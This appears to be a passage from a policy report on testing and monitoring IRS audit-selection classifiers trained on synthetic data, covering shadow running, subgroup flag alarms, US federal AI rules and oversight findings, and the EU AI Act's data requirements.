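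Shadow running is especially useful for a classifier trained on synthetic data, because synthetic records may be tidier than live ones. If the share of returns above the cut-off is twice what the developers expected, or the selection rate ratio is far from the existing system's, they can investigate before anyone receives an audit letter.

Shadow running alone, though, produces no audit results for the returns that only the new classifier flags. To get those results, the agency has to audit a random selection of these returns, as described in the previous section. Shadow running also can't show how people will respond once the classifier is in use. Tax preparers may learn which entries get a return flagged and change how they fill in returns.

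After launch, the two systems can swap roles, with the agency acting on the new classifier's results and running the old one in the background for comparison. The agency should also keep auditing a small random share of returns. Otherwise, all the evidence about the new classifier's performance will soon come from returns it flagged.

#### Counting flags by subgroup

The agency can count flags by subgroup from the first day, before any audit finishes. Suppose it flags 1,000 returns a month and expects 100 of them to come from a smaller subgroup. Chance would usually move that number by about 9 or 10, so an alarm set at 128 would almost never go off by accident. The generator's error in the earlier example raised the count to 157, which would set off the alarm in the first month.

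With only 100 flags a month, the same error would raise the subgroup's count from 10 to about 16. One month's count would rarely be convincing evidence, but a three-month total usually would be. Under the yearly demographic review that the IRS has promised, a faulty classifier would stay in use for a whole filing season.

The expected number of flags changes over the year with the mix of returns. People owed refunds tend to file early, so a subgroup with many EITC claimants may account for more flags in February than in June. The old classifier's list for the same month is therefore a better benchmark than last month's count. An alarm shows only that selection has changed. The agency needs random audits in the subgroup to find out whether the change is justified.

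### Who has to test and disclose in the United States

The main US rules on federal agencies' use of AI come from M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. The tax agency's own policy, IRS (2026), took effect in February 2026. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes any AI that influences whether the agency audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return it examines.

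For such uses, staff must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The impact assessment must cover the quality and appropriateness of the data. These are the right subjects, but the policy's list of required elements doesn't specify a test on held-out real cases or a comparison of selection rates between subgroups. A team could train a classifier on synthetic data, test it only on more synthetic data and record that it had tested the classifier.

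Despite the presumption, the official responsible for an AI tool can conclude that it is not high-impact, perhaps because an examiner makes the final decision and the score is therefore not a "principal basis" for it. The official must record the reasons, and the agency's chief data officer can overrule the decision. The Treasury's chief AI officer can waive particular safeguards, subject to a yearly review, and pilots can run without some of them. Systems that only follow rules written by people don't count as AI, which probably excludes many of the simple filters the IRS uses to select returns for audits by mail.

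Staff must list the models and datasets used in every deployed AI tool and update the list when they retrain a model or add a data source, which could reveal the use of synthetic data. This record is internal, however, and the IRS's inventories have been unreliable. Besides the omissions described earlier, GAO found in March 2026 that more than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency. Another 43 tools were started before August 2022 but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The team that oversees AI at the IRS said it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

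The public version is even harder to follow. FedScoop counted 61 IRS entries in the Treasury's January 2026 inventory, up from 49 a year earlier. Only 25 of them matched tools that the IRS could have disclosed in June 2025, so the rest must have been newer tools or ones the IRS had described differently. GAO (2026) filled part of the gap by publishing details of 57 tools.

Written evidence of testing is scarce too. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reported on a TIGTA review from that September. Of the five AI tools for which TIGTA gave figures, only one had documents describing how staff had tested it. IRS staff said they had checked the data for their tools but had not made it a priority to document or standardise how they did so. They may well have done the checks, but without records nobody else can tell whether the test cases were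 real, whether the developers had kept them apart from the training data or whether anyone had compared subgroups.

The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already adopted standard procedures for assessing data. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact tools in use as of November 2026.

### The European Union's rules on data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for systems the Act classes as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

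The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. It would probably cover models like those in Amsterdam and Sweden. Tax audits are mostly outside it. According to the Act's preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as law enforcement AI, and the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A city may therefore have to meet stricter data standards when it checks a welfare application than a national tax agency does when it picks people to audit.

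The Act as adopted also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. For a small subgroup, synthetic test records can give a precise but wrong answer, so an agency would have good grounds for using real records. But it would need at least a few real audits from the subgroup to show that the synthetic test had failed.
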